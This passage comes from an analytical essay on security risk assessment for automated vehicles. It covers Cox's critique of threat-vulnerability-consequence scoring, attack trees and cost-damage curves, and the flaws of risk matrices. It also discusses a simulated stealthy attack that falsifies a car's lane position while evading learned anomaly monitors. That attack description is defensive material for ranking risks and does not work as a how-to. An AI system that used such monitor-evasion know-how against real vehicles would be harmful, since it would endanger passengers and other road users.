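| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Interfuser has a safety controller that limits what the model can make the car do. Sahu and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to this controller, but it also made the car drive so cautiously that it ran out of time even when there was no attack. The scores appear to come from single runs on one 1.1-kilometre route, and Interfuser scored higher under some other attacks than it did without one. Small differences between scores are therefore weak evidence, but the fall from 100 to 18 is too large to dismiss easily.

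### Harm that a system-level measure can miss

The Transfuser run with blur in every fourth frame also shows how much the assessment depends on the choice of system-level measure. The car's total penalty was 0.18, which only one combination of the listed offences gives, a collision with a pedestrian and two with other vehicles (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). Yet the car stayed closer to the lane centre than it did without an attack, at 0.13 metres on average instead of 0.23, so lateral displacement alone would suggest that the attack improved the driving.

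A drone can also crash more often even when it stays closer to its intended state on average. *ASGARD* (2026) tests a guard that corrects a drone's flight commands when an attacker tampers with them. When the attacker altered one kind of command at a time, the guarded drone never crashed and drifted about 0.30 metres from its intended state on average. It crashed in 10% of missions when the attacker altered all of them together, though its average drift was slightly smaller, at 0.26 metres.

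Some attacks do harm without causing dangerous driving. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes one in which a vehicle with a display on its rear gradually leads a self-driving car away from its route to a place the attacker chose. The car drives normally throughout, so it may avoid collisions, stay in its lane and stop at every sign, and a passenger may not notice the change of route. A tester would detect this harm only by also recording whether the car reached the passenger's destination.

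## How effort and damage depend on each other

An assessor calculates expected loss by multiplying the likelihood of an attack by the damage it would do. An attacker may try harder when an attack would do more damage, so the likelihood may depend on the damage. Separate estimates work for a worn bearing because it fails at the same rate however much damage the failure does.

Suppose a sticker attack costs €5,000 and has a 30% chance of success. If success is worth €10,000 to the attacker, the average gain is €3,000 and the attack loses money. If a more damaging version with the same cost and chance of success is worth €30,000, the average gain rises to €9,000 and the attack becomes profitable. The greater damage makes an attempt more likely, even though the attack is just as hard.

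### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The main dispute about this comes from research on terrorism, where US agencies multiply three factors:

*Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence*

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it takes place, and consequence is the damage a successful attack does. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, describes the product of the three as widely used. This product is the expected-loss formula for a single kind of attack, with different names for the terms.

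Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that multiplying these three terms gives a poor guide to spending. His central objection is that intelligent attackers adapt to what they learn. They can look at the defences before choosing a target, so threat depends on what the defender does.

For example, an attacker picks at random between two attacks, each of which would certainly do €1 million of damage. Each attack has a threat of 0.5 and therefore a risk of €500,000. If one is blocked, the attacker switches to the other, so the expected loss stays at €1 million instead of halving.

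Cox also objected that the formula ignores correlations between the factors. Suppose a sticker works 90% of the time in clear weather and 10% of the time in rain, and half of all days are clear and the rest rainy. A test on randomly chosen days would give a vulnerability of 50%. An attacker who waits for clear weather will succeed 90% of the time, so the formula would understate the loss by almost half. Using 90% instead would correct the result, but the assessor would have to know whether the attacker will wait.

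### How the product can misdirect spending

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which an attacker can carry out only one of two plans and wants the one more likely to succeed. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the plans or to 200,000 for each.

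The standard analysis predicts plan B with certainty. On that prediction, defending only against B would save 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget would save 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the money should go to B.

But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. If it won't, which has a probability of 0.4, the attacker tries A instead. Splitting the budget now saves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000 lives, while defending against B still saves 540,000. The table shows the expected deaths under three assumptions about the attacker's research:

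| What the attacker can find out | No extra defence | Defend against A | Defend against B | Split the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 720,000 | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 720,000 | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can compare the worst result in each column. Splitting the budget then looks best, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, known as robust optimisation, when it's unclear what the attacker knows. But splitting doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can't find out anything.

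The table doesn't support Brown and Cox's further claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker then sometimes gives up. The attacker gives up only when both plans would have failed, and without extra defences the expected deaths are higher than if the attacker knew nothing.

In this example, the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. If attackers do see it, their response can make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they seem too hard, and picks the middle one. The attacks ranked most likely then have a probability of zero.

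Records of past attacks can mislead as well. Brown and Cox invented these figures to show how:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups. A looks more dangerous in the last row only because the well-trained attackers have mostly used it, so a defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If everyone switched to B and each group kept its current success rate with B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to about 49%. Averages of published success rates for attacks on machine learning could mislead in the same way if the most skilled research groups have mostly tested one kind of attack.

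### The defence of the product

Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), who had called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability, whether of an attack or an equipment failure, depends on what the assessor currently knows. They named attackers' ability to adapt as a major challenge, suggested game theory as an additional tool and doubted that any single method would be enough.

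In *Letter to the Editor* (2011), two of them, Ezell and Collins, replied to the criticism. According to the passages that Brown and Cox quote, they said that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. They objected that "simple toy examples" didn't show that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. They also rejected the suggestion that expert judgement about adversaries is worse than guessing, and pointed to a military system for forecasting crises whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision.

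Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot account for facts that only the attacker knows. They also pointed out that a single counterexample, however simple, can disprove a general claim. On the forecasting system, they quoted an evaluation that found naive models could come close to those standards largely by assuming that the recent past would continue. Such models miss every start and end of a conflict.

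Brown and Cox are right that using the product to allocate money can send it to the wrong place, as their examples prove. But the examples are invented, so they don't show how often this happens. The objection about scale also still partly holds, because neither of their papers tests an alternative on records of real attacks.

### Letting the threat respond to the defence

The product can survive Cox's main objection if the assessor recalculates the threat after every change in the defences. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, do this by estimating how attractive each attack is to the attacker:

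*U = P · G − (1 − P) · L − C*

Here *P* is the chance of success as the attacker sees it, *G* is the gain from success, *L* is the loss from failure and *C* is the cost of the attack. The more attractive an attack is compared with the others, the larger its share of the expected attacks.

A countermeasure that reduces the loss from one attack route can increase the overall risk by shifting attackers to a more damaging route. Suppose attackers can take two routes, with expected losses to the defender of €2 million and €10 million per attack, and that they choose each route with a probability proportional to its expected loss. One in six takes the less damaging route, and the average loss is €8.7 million per attack. If a countermeasure halves the expected loss on that route to €1 million, only one in eleven takes it, and the average loss rises to €9.2 million.

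McGill and colleagues found this effect in a made-up example of an explosive attack on a chemical storage tank:

| Countermeasure | Cost per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $18,899 |
| Better access control in one zone | $1,000 | $19,003 |
| Better detection at the perimeter, with signs | $2,500 | $19,248 |
| Vehicle barriers | $5,000 | $2,935 |

The two cheaper measures increase the expected loss by 0.6% and 1.8%, because they push attackers towards more damaging routes. These increases are small and depend on the assumption that the total rate of attacks on all possible targets stays constant. Some attackers might give up instead. McGill and colleagues acknowledge that the rate isn't really constant and is very hard to estimate.

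Cox prefers a two-level model, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. If the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, the defender looks for

*min over d of [max over a of D(a, d)]*,

where *D(a, d)* is the damage from attack *a* against defence *d*, and the maximum covers only attacks the attacker can afford. No probability of attack appears in this formula. The defender does need to know which attacks are possible, what they cost and how much damage they do.

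### Attack trees

An attack tree organises this information in a diagram. The root is the attacker's final goal, the leaves are basic steps, such as breaking into a building, and the other nodes are intermediate goals. An OR node requires at least one of the nodes below it, and an AND node requires all of them. Two branches may share a step, in which case the diagram is a directed acyclic graph and not strictly a tree.

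*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) gives each basic step a cost and each node a damage value. If the attacker takes the set of steps *x*, the total cost *c(x)* is the sum of the costs of those steps, and the total damage *d(x)* is the sum of the damage at every node the attack reaches. An attack can do damage without reaching the root. For example, someone who tries to blow open a cash machine may wreck it without getting the money.

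In their small example, an attacker can stop production at a factory with a cyberattack or by destroying a robot, which requires both a break-in and a bomb. Stopping production does $200,000 of damage, losing the robot adds $100,000 and the break-in adds $10,000. Three steps give eight combinations, including doing nothing. These are the other seven:

| Steps taken | Cost | Damage | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
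| Cyberattack | 1 | $200,000 | No |
| Break-in | 2 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Bomb | 3 | $0 | Yes |
| Cyberattack and break-in | 3 | $210,000 | No |
| Cyberattack and bomb | 4 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Break-in and bomb | 5 | $310,000 | No |
| All three | 6 | $310,000 | Yes |

One attack dominates another if it is at least as good for the attacker on both effort (here a single cost) and damage, and better on one of them. Breier and Hou compare attacks on car hardware in the same way. The Pareto front is the set of cost and damage pairs for attacks that no other attack dominates. For the factory, the pairs are (0, 0), (1, 200), (3, 210) and (5, 310), with damage in thousands of dollars. Joining them in steps gives the cost-damage curve, which shows the greatest damage an attacker can do with each budget.

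The curve answers two questions about budgets:

- What is the greatest damage an attacker can do with a budget of *U*? In symbols, this is max *d(x)* subject to *c(x) ≤ U*. For the factory, a budget of 2 allows $200,000 of damage.
- What is the smallest budget with which an attacker can do damage of at least *L*? This is min *c(x)* subject to *d(x) ≥ L*. For $300,000 of damage, the answer is 5.

### A curve for four attacks on a sign recogniser

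The costs and damage below are illustrative. The attacker can carry out only one of the four attacks. The combined attack uses both a laser and printed images.

| Attack | Cost | Damage | Damage divided by cost | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | No |
| Patch | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | No |
| Laser | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | Yes, by the patch |
| Combined attack | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | No |

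Dividing damage by effort ranks the printed image first and the combined attack third. A manufacturer following this ranking would address the printed image first, although it does the least damage of the four. An attacker with an effort budget of 12 can do 9 units of damage and has no reason to stop at 2 just because they took little effort.

The curve also shows which attackers a defence would affect. One possible defence doubles the effort needed for the patch attack, from 3 to 6. Another makes lasers harder to use, which adds 5 to the effort needed for both the laser attack and the combined attack.

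| Attacker's budget | Greatest damage now | If the patch costs 6 | If lasers cost 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Doubling the patch's cost reduces the damage only for budgets from 3 up to just under 6, so it helps against a budget of 5 but not 12. The laser defence helps against a budget of 12 but not 5, even though the laser on its own is dominated. Dropping dominated attacks from the list would therefore be a mistake, since they may be part of a stronger attack.

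A manufacturer still has to decide which budgets to worry about. If 90% of attackers have a budget of 5 and 10% have a budget of 12, the average damage per attack is 5.4. The patch defence lowers it to 2.7 and the laser defence to 5.0. With the shares reversed, the average is 8.6, which the patch defence lowers to 8.3 and the laser defence to 5.0. The curve doesn't depend on these shares, so a reader who doubts a guess about them can change it without measuring the attacks again.

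### Calculating the curve

A tree with *n* basic steps has 2ⁿ possible attacks, so checking each one becomes impractical as *n* grows. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga prove that deciding whether an attack can do a given amount of damage within a given budget is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof uses the knapsack problem of finding the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit.

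If no branches share a step, the method works from the leaves up. At each node it records each attack's cost, its damage so far and whether it reaches the node. It discards an attack if another is at least as good on all three values. The third value matters because the bomb alone does no damage but makes it possible to destroy the robot. A method that compared only cost and damage would discard the bomb and miss the $310,000 attack.

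This method would count some effort and damage twice if branches share steps. For those trees, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga use integer linear programming. They represent each node as a variable that is 0 or 1, write the AND and OR rules as linear inequalities, and find the front with a standard solver.

Neither method avoids the worst case, in which the front contains all 2ⁿ attacks that can be built from n steps. This happens, for example, when the effort and damage of the steps are both 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because no attack then dominates any other.

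The method for trees without shared steps also works when steps can fail. It replaces damage with expected damage and records the probability of reaching each node. Suppose the break-in succeeds with probability 0.9 and the bomb with probability 0.4, independently. The probability that only the break-in succeeds is 0.54, and the probability that both succeed is 0.36, so the expected damage is 0.54 × $10,000 + 0.36 × $310,000 = $117,000. The published figure of $112,000 comes from swapping two of the outcomes. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga left trees with both shared steps and uncertain success as an open problem.

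### Two case studies

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga tried the methods on two attack trees from earlier research. One covers a wireless sensor network that tracks giant pandas in a reserve in China, where an attacker wants to learn the animals' locations. The other covers a data server behind a firewall. The table shows how long an ordinary computer took to find the front:

| System | From the leaves up | Integer programming | Checking every attack |
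|---|---|---|---|
| Panda sensors, steps always succeed | 0.044 s | 0.438 s | 34 hours |
| Panda sensors, steps may fail | 0.047 s | not applicable | 49 hours |
| Data server | not applicable | 0.380 s | 80 s |

The panda tree has 22 basic steps and therefore about 4.2 million possible attacks, but only a few are on the front. Each of those includes at least one of three attacks that take little effort and do a lot of damage: an internal leak of location data, theft of the base station or theft of its code. When steps can fail, the front has 31 attacks, and all of them include the internal leak, so preventing that leak is the operator's clear first priority.

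The speed is impressive, but the input is weaker. The costs in the panda study are unitless scores from 1 to 5, and adding them is questionable because the steps on an ordinal scale may not be equal. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga obtained the success probabilities by converting a five-point detection score to values from 0.1 to 0.9.

The data server example uses a better measure of effort, the attacker's time in seconds. Its Pareto front contains five attacks besides doing nothing, and each includes all the steps of the one before, so the operator can work through the defences in that order. A search for only the minimal ways to reach the root would have found one of the five.

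### What the curve still needs

A cost-damage curve needs one unit for all attacker effort, which is realistic only if a single resource limits the attacker or the assessor can convert other resources into money. Recent work on vehicles still lacks such a unit. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) measures how far attacks push a simulated electric car off course during a lane change, with a hazard limit of 0.9 metres, but it only rates attacker effort on the automotive standard's five factors. It therefore reports effort and impact separately and combines them only in the standard's risk value.

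Damage also needs a common unit. Metres off course would work for comparing attacks on a lane keeper with each other, but not with attacks on a sign recogniser. If the assessor keeps deaths and financial loss separate, one attack dominates another only if it is at least as good for the attacker on effort, deaths and financial loss, so the assessor can rule out fewer attacks.

The list of attacks also has to be complete. If an attacker could use the printed image and the patch together, and their damage added up, the pair would take 4 units of effort and do 7 units of damage. An attacker limited to 5 units of effort could then do 7 units of damage instead of 5. A missing attack can only make the true curve higher than the published one, so a published curve is a lower limit on what attackers can do, even if all its effort and damage figures are right. Repeating an attack can also raise the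 true curve, because extra copies of a finished patch take little extra effort but may do far more damage.

The effort and damage figures are uncertain. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024), which calls accurate values a key bottleneck, replaces single numbers with ranges in which each value has a degree of plausibility. *QuADTool* (2024), a program for drawing and analysing attack trees, accepts estimates with a stated margin of error and confidence level. Both carry the uncertainty through to the result, but neither can identify attacks missing from the tree.

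Other extensions model attackers who adapt. The attacker in the 2023 method pays for every step in advance and can't change plans if one fails. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) lets the attacker see which components have failed before choosing the next step, and calculates the Pareto front between cost and probability of success. Attack-defence trees add countermeasures to the diagram, and *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (2025) applies them to connected cars.

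Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes*, come closest to what Cox asked for. In their model, the defender pays for countermeasures first, then the attacker sees them and picks the cheapest attack that still works. They calculated the Pareto front of the defender's spending against the attacker's cost for trees with up to 325 nodes. A manufacturer could use this front to see how much each increase in the security budget raises the cost of an attack. But the front leaves out damage, so it doesn't distinguish an attack that dents a bumper from one that causes a fatal crash if both reach the attacker's goal.

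## What a single rating loses and what decisions need

A cost-damage curve gives a manufacturer a range of attacks to consider, but an approval authority either approves a vehicle or refuses it, and a security team has to choose what to fix first. A single rating suits these decisions and does harm only if the information it leaves out would have changed them.

### How well a matrix ranks risks

Single ratings often come from a matrix like the one in the automotive standard. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) defined the true size of a risk as its likelihood times its severity and found that a typical matrix may compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks correctly and unambiguously. If likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that severe events tend to be rare, the matrix's rankings can be worse than random.

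A two-by-two matrix is enough to show this. Both scales run from 0 to 1, with the cut at 0.5. A risk is high if both values are above the cut, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

B gets the higher rating although it is less than half as large as A.

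The ratings guarantee the right order only when one risk is rated high and the other low, which is true of one pair in eight if risks are spread evenly over the matrix. The other pairs can still be ranked correctly. If an assessor tosses a coin whenever two ratings are equal, this matrix puts about 76% of all pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for pure guessing.

The result is very different under negative correlation. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain that Cox used risks for which

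*likelihood = z − severity*.

A and B both fit this formula with *z* = 0.75. The product is largest in the middle of that line, where the matrix gives a low rating, and falls towards both ends, where the rating is medium. Every risk rated medium on the line is therefore smaller than every risk rated low. If equal ratings are again decided by coin toss, and risks are spread evenly along the line, the matrix ranks only 28% of pairs correctly.

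A finer grid reduces these errors but can't remove them. Risks of equal size lie on a curve, while the edges of the cells are straight, so some cells always contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through the three rules that Cox proposed to limit the damage:

- Every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one.
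- A small increase in likelihood and severity must not move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top.
- Risks of equal size should get the same rating, at least in the top and bottom categories.

For a four-by-four matrix with three colours and evenly spaced scales, only one colouring satisfies all three rules. The cells with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity are green, the four cells in the opposite corner are red, and the rest are yellow. The oil-industry magazine JPT reports that most papers in one review broke such rules, for example by having red cells that were less risky than yellow ones.

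The automotive standard's example matrix also has four levels on each scale. Companies that act on risk values of 3 or more in effect treat six cells as red, two more than Cox's rules allow. If the levels were evenly spaced, a threat with an impact of 0.8 (severe) and a feasibility of 0.3 (low) would have a product of 0.24 and a risk value of 3, while a threat with an impact of 0.7 (major) and a feasibility of 0.45 (low) would have a product of 0.315 but a risk value of only 2. The company would act on the smaller risk and leave the larger one. The standard doesn't define the width of its levels, so nobody can tell how often this happens in real assessments.

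### From theory to real ratings

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for reversals, in which a matrix gives the smaller risk the higher rating, in real data on 12 infections that blood transfusions could pass on in Canada. Although frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the infections rated medium had larger calculated risks than those rated low. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding invented data points. However, the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

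That is one small data set, and the researchers assigned the severity values by judgement, but it suggests that a negative correlation does not always produce the theoretical worst case.

Other errors arise before anyone looks at the matrix. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, sorted by the stage at which they occur: choosing the factors, rating them, combining the ratings, ranking the results and making a decision. For instance, an expert who is nearly certain and one who is mostly guessing may both enter "medium", and the difference in confidence is lost. After the decision, years may pass before an event shows whether the rating was right.

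In one example, Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every half-year. On his four-level scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. The plane scores 4 and 1, which multiply to 4. The car therefore ranks as the higher risk, even though the plane leaks more oil, at 200 litres a year. Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the ranking is even further off than he says.

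Krisper wants assessors to replace risk matrices with ranges and probabilities. He concedes that missing factors and late feedback also affect quantitative methods. The switch is easy for oil leaks because anyone can measure litres, but the lack of attack records still makes it difficult for attacks on cars.

### Whether damaging attacks take more effort

Cox's worst case for risk matrices would apply to attacks on machine learning if the most damaging attacks also took the most effort and were therefore rare. Attacks on a cost-damage curve always follow this pattern, so a matrix works worst for a team that rates only those attacks.

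The pattern is much less clear in a full list of attacks. In the ratings by Kühr and colleagues, projected images took less effort than stickers on a stop sign and had a higher impact. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) made a larger comparison, simulating seven attacks on a lane-keeping system. In their main attack, someone with access to the car's internal network falsifies the car's reported position in the lane, so the car drifts while its readings look normal. They tested one version that requires confidential design data and another that requires only recordings of normal driving.

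Seven monitors checked for signs of tampering. Five were machine-learning models trained on normal driving, one compared the readings with the car's expected motion, and one reported missing messages. The steering controller was conventional, so the experiment mainly tests learned monitors rather than a learned controller.

| Attack | Attack potential | Largest displacement | Highest alarm rate of any monitor | Standard risk value | Value with detection factor |
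|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy, without design data | 8 | 1.27 m | 2.4% | 5 | 4.91 |
| Stealthy, with design data | 21 | 1.25 m | 2.2% | 3 | 2.96 |
| Frozen reading | 1 | 63.95 m | 66% | 5 | 2.35 |
| Replayed readings | 8 | 23.17 m | 79% | 5 | 1.83 |
| Random readings | 1 | 24.88 m | 99.9% | 5 | 1.01 |
| No readings | 1 | 1.02 m | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |
| Added noise | 1 | 0.16 m | 32% | 1 | 1.00 |

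The rank correlation between effort and displacement is about −0.06, so attacks that took more effort did not push the car further. The extra effort made them harder to detect. If the car could respond safely to every attack that its monitors flag, the attacks rated at 1 point would do no harm, and an attacker would need at least 8 points to force the car out of its lane. Whether damage rises with effort therefore depends on whether we count damage that a working safety response would prevent.

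### Five attacks with the same risk value

The two stealthy attacks had almost the same effect, but the attack potential was 21 points for the one that needed design data and 8 for the one that didn't. This raised feasibility from low to high and the risk value from 3 to 5. Only 7 points of the 13-point difference came from the knowledge factor. The rest came from the researchers' judgement that the simpler attack takes less time (3 points) and less expertise (3 points). If they had changed only the knowledge factor, the total would have been 14, with a risk value of 4.

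Four cruder attacks were also rated 5, because their impact was severe and their feasibility high. But at least one monitor flagged each of them in 66% to 100% of samples, while no monitor flagged the stealthy attack made without design data in more than 2.4% of samples. None of the standard's five feasibility factors reflects this difference.

Rating all five attacks "5" doesn't help a manufacturer choose countermeasures. The monitor for missing messages always caught the attack that withheld readings, which the five learned monitors missed completely. A manufacturer that already has the missing-message monitor should make sure that the car responds safely to its alarm. For the stealthy attack, the manufacturer has to keep the false data off the network or find a better way to detect them.

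The standard's method can capture part of this difference if the engineers re-rate each attack with the monitors in place. If an alarm brings the car safely to a stop, the damage scenario no longer occurs and the risk value goes down. But the engineers need to have measured the alarms and the car's response, and the risk value alone doesn't show whether they did.

### Adding detection to the score

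For this reason, ud din and Ahmed add a factor, *E*, to the standard's formula for combining impact (*I*) and feasibility (*F*):

*R = 1 + I·F·E*, with *E = 1 − highest alarm rate*.

*E* is the share of samples that the best monitor misses. For the frozen reading, *I* and *F* are both 2 and *E* is 0.338, so the risk value is 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.338 = 2.35. Including *E* breaks the five-way tie and ranks the stealthy attack without design data clearly highest.

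Its weakness is that it treats an alarm as if it prevented harm. All four cruder attacks forced the simulated car out of its lane even though monitors flagged them, because the simulation included no response to alarms. Krisper raises the same objection to an older engineering method that lowers the risk score of easily detected hazards, and questions whether detection makes a hazard less severe. It does if the car can react in time, but the alarm rate doesn't show whether it can.

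The share of flagged samples is also a poor measure of whether a monitor detects an attack. The system takes 1,000 samples a second, so a monitor that flags 66% of them will probably raise an alarm almost immediately. In that case, the 34% it misses hardly matters, so the factor overstates the remaining risk.

False alarms make the opposite error possible. The researchers set each monitor to flag 1% of samples in normal driving, which is about ten false alarms a second. A car could not brake for every alarm, so a practical system would have to count them over a longer period, and it might then detect the stealthy attack. Over the 9.6 seconds of the attack, a monitor would flag about 96 samples at the normal rate of 1%, but about 230 at a rate of 2.4%. But alarms tend to cluster, and an unfamiliar manoeuvre might raise the count without any attack.

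Ud din and Ahmed report impact, stealth and cost separately before combining them, because impact and stealth are measurements while cost is a rating. A reader who rejects the detection factor can therefore combine the same results differently.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

Each result is the average of three simulated runs of a single lane change. The gap between 2.4% and 66% is probably too large to be due to chance, but three runs can't show how the results would vary between cars, roads and manoeuvres.

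Some of the physical results are unrealistic. The simulation reports a sideways displacement of 64 metres, but the car travels at 5.56 metres a second (20 km/h) and covers only about 53 metres during the attack. The simulation uses a simplified linear model, which probably stops being valid once the car turns sharply. The largest displacements are best read as "far off the road". The low speed also makes it debatable whether every lane departure deserves the rating "severe".

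One of the ratings is borderline. Withholding readings kept the car outside its lane for 1.02 seconds on average, just over the researchers' one-second threshold between major and severe. An average a few hundredths of a second shorter would have lowered the standard risk value from 5 to 4.

### Decisions that need one answer

Teams still have to choose which threats to address. Julian Talbot (2018), who defends risk matrices while accepting many of Cox's criticisms, says they produce timely results in workshops and present complex data concisely. That helps a team that has to sort a hundred threats in one afternoon.

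Adding more ratings can leave the team with the same problem. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) applied four public rating systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft products. The systems included CVSS and two that estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. After grouping the scores into categories, they found almost no agreement beyond chance. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Much of this disagreement is legitimate because severity and likelihood are different, but a team that consults all four systems still has to decide which flaw to fix first.

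Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, also found that rating systems disagreed, this time about flaws in a reconstructed power-grid network. They recommend using several signals but suggest two formulas that would combine them back into a single score. They acknowledge that the weights in one formula are subjective, that changing them can substantially alter the ranking, and that neither formula has been validated.

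### Decision trees

The fourth system in both studies, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), avoids scores. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, part of the SSVC documentation, argues that "decisions are not numbers". Its example is a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9. The designers of CVSS allow for an error of half a point either way, so the flaw has about a 40% chance of belonging in the "critical" category, which starts at 9.0. CERT/CC accepts that numbers are useful if the data exist and everyone agrees on how to measure, but says neither condition is yet met for software flaws.

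The version from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses four questions:

- Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so?
- Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
- Can an attacker automate the exploit?
- How badly would an attack affect the organisation's mission and public well-being?

The answers lead to one of four actions. "Track" and "Track*" mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means fixing it sooner, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which answer led to it.

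A tree can lose as much detail as a matrix, because both are tables that turn a few graded answers into a category. In the power-grid data, 621 of 659 records ended up in "Track". The categories are useless for ranking those 621, but they do identify what to fix ahead of schedule, since only 29 records were in "Attend" or "Act". The result can also depend heavily on one answer. When Koscinski and colleagues assumed a medium effect on mission and well-being, 58 of the 600 flaws fell into the top three categories, compared with more than half when they assumed a high effect.

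### Four ways to choose between the lane-keeping attacks

The seven simulated attacks show how the ways of choosing differ in practice.

A manufacturer can set a threshold for each indicator and act on attacks that cross all of them. In the study, an attack succeeds if it pushes the car at least 0.9 metres off course and no monitor flags more than 3% of samples. Only the two stealthy attacks qualify. If the manufacturer also requires high feasibility, only the one carried out without design data remains. This rule is quick to apply and easy to audit, but it would exclude an attack that a monitor flags in 3.1% of samples, however much damage the attack did. It also excludes all four cruder attacks, which is safe only if the car responds well to alarms.

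**Domination.** The manufacturer compares the attacks on effort, displacement and stealth, and sets aside any that another attack dominates. The frozen reading dominates the other three crude attacks that force the car out of its lane. The four remaining attacks include the added noise, which does no harm but is stealthier than the frozen reading, and the stealthy attack with design data, which remains only because its alarm rate is 0.2 percentage points lower. Domination gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. It could also lead a manufacturer to neglect the attack that withholds readings, which only one of the seven monitors detects.

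**A decision tree.** An illustrative tree for this system could ask three questions:

1. Does the attack force the car out of its lane? If not, keep watching it.
2. Does the car detect the attack and stop safely in time? If so, keep the monitor and test it regularly.
3. Is the attack's feasibility high? If so, fix the problem before selling the car. If not, set a date for fixing it.

The added-noise attack stops at the tree's first question. The stealthy attack without design data needs a fix before sale, and the one with design data needs a fix by a set date. The tree can't place the four cruder attacks because nobody has tested whether the car would stop safely. The manufacturer can see from this which test to run next, but not from the standard risk value of 5.

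The manufacturer can publish the risk value together with the figures behind it, as CVSS requires with its vector string. For the stealthy attack without design data, the entry could read "risk value 5 (8 points, severe, 1.27 m, flagged in 2.4% of samples)". An authority can sort entries by risk value, and an engineer can use the rest to choose a countermeasure.

| Method | Result for the seven attacks | What someone has to decide in advance |
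|---|---|---|
| Standard risk value alone | Five attacks tie at 5 | The levels and the matrix |
| Thresholds | One or two attacks need action | A limit for each indicator |
| Domination | Four attacks remain | Which indicators count |
| Decision tree | Three attacks get an action, and four need another test | The questions and the actions |
| Score with components | Five attacks tie at 5, but their differences are visible | The levels, the matrix and which figures to publish |

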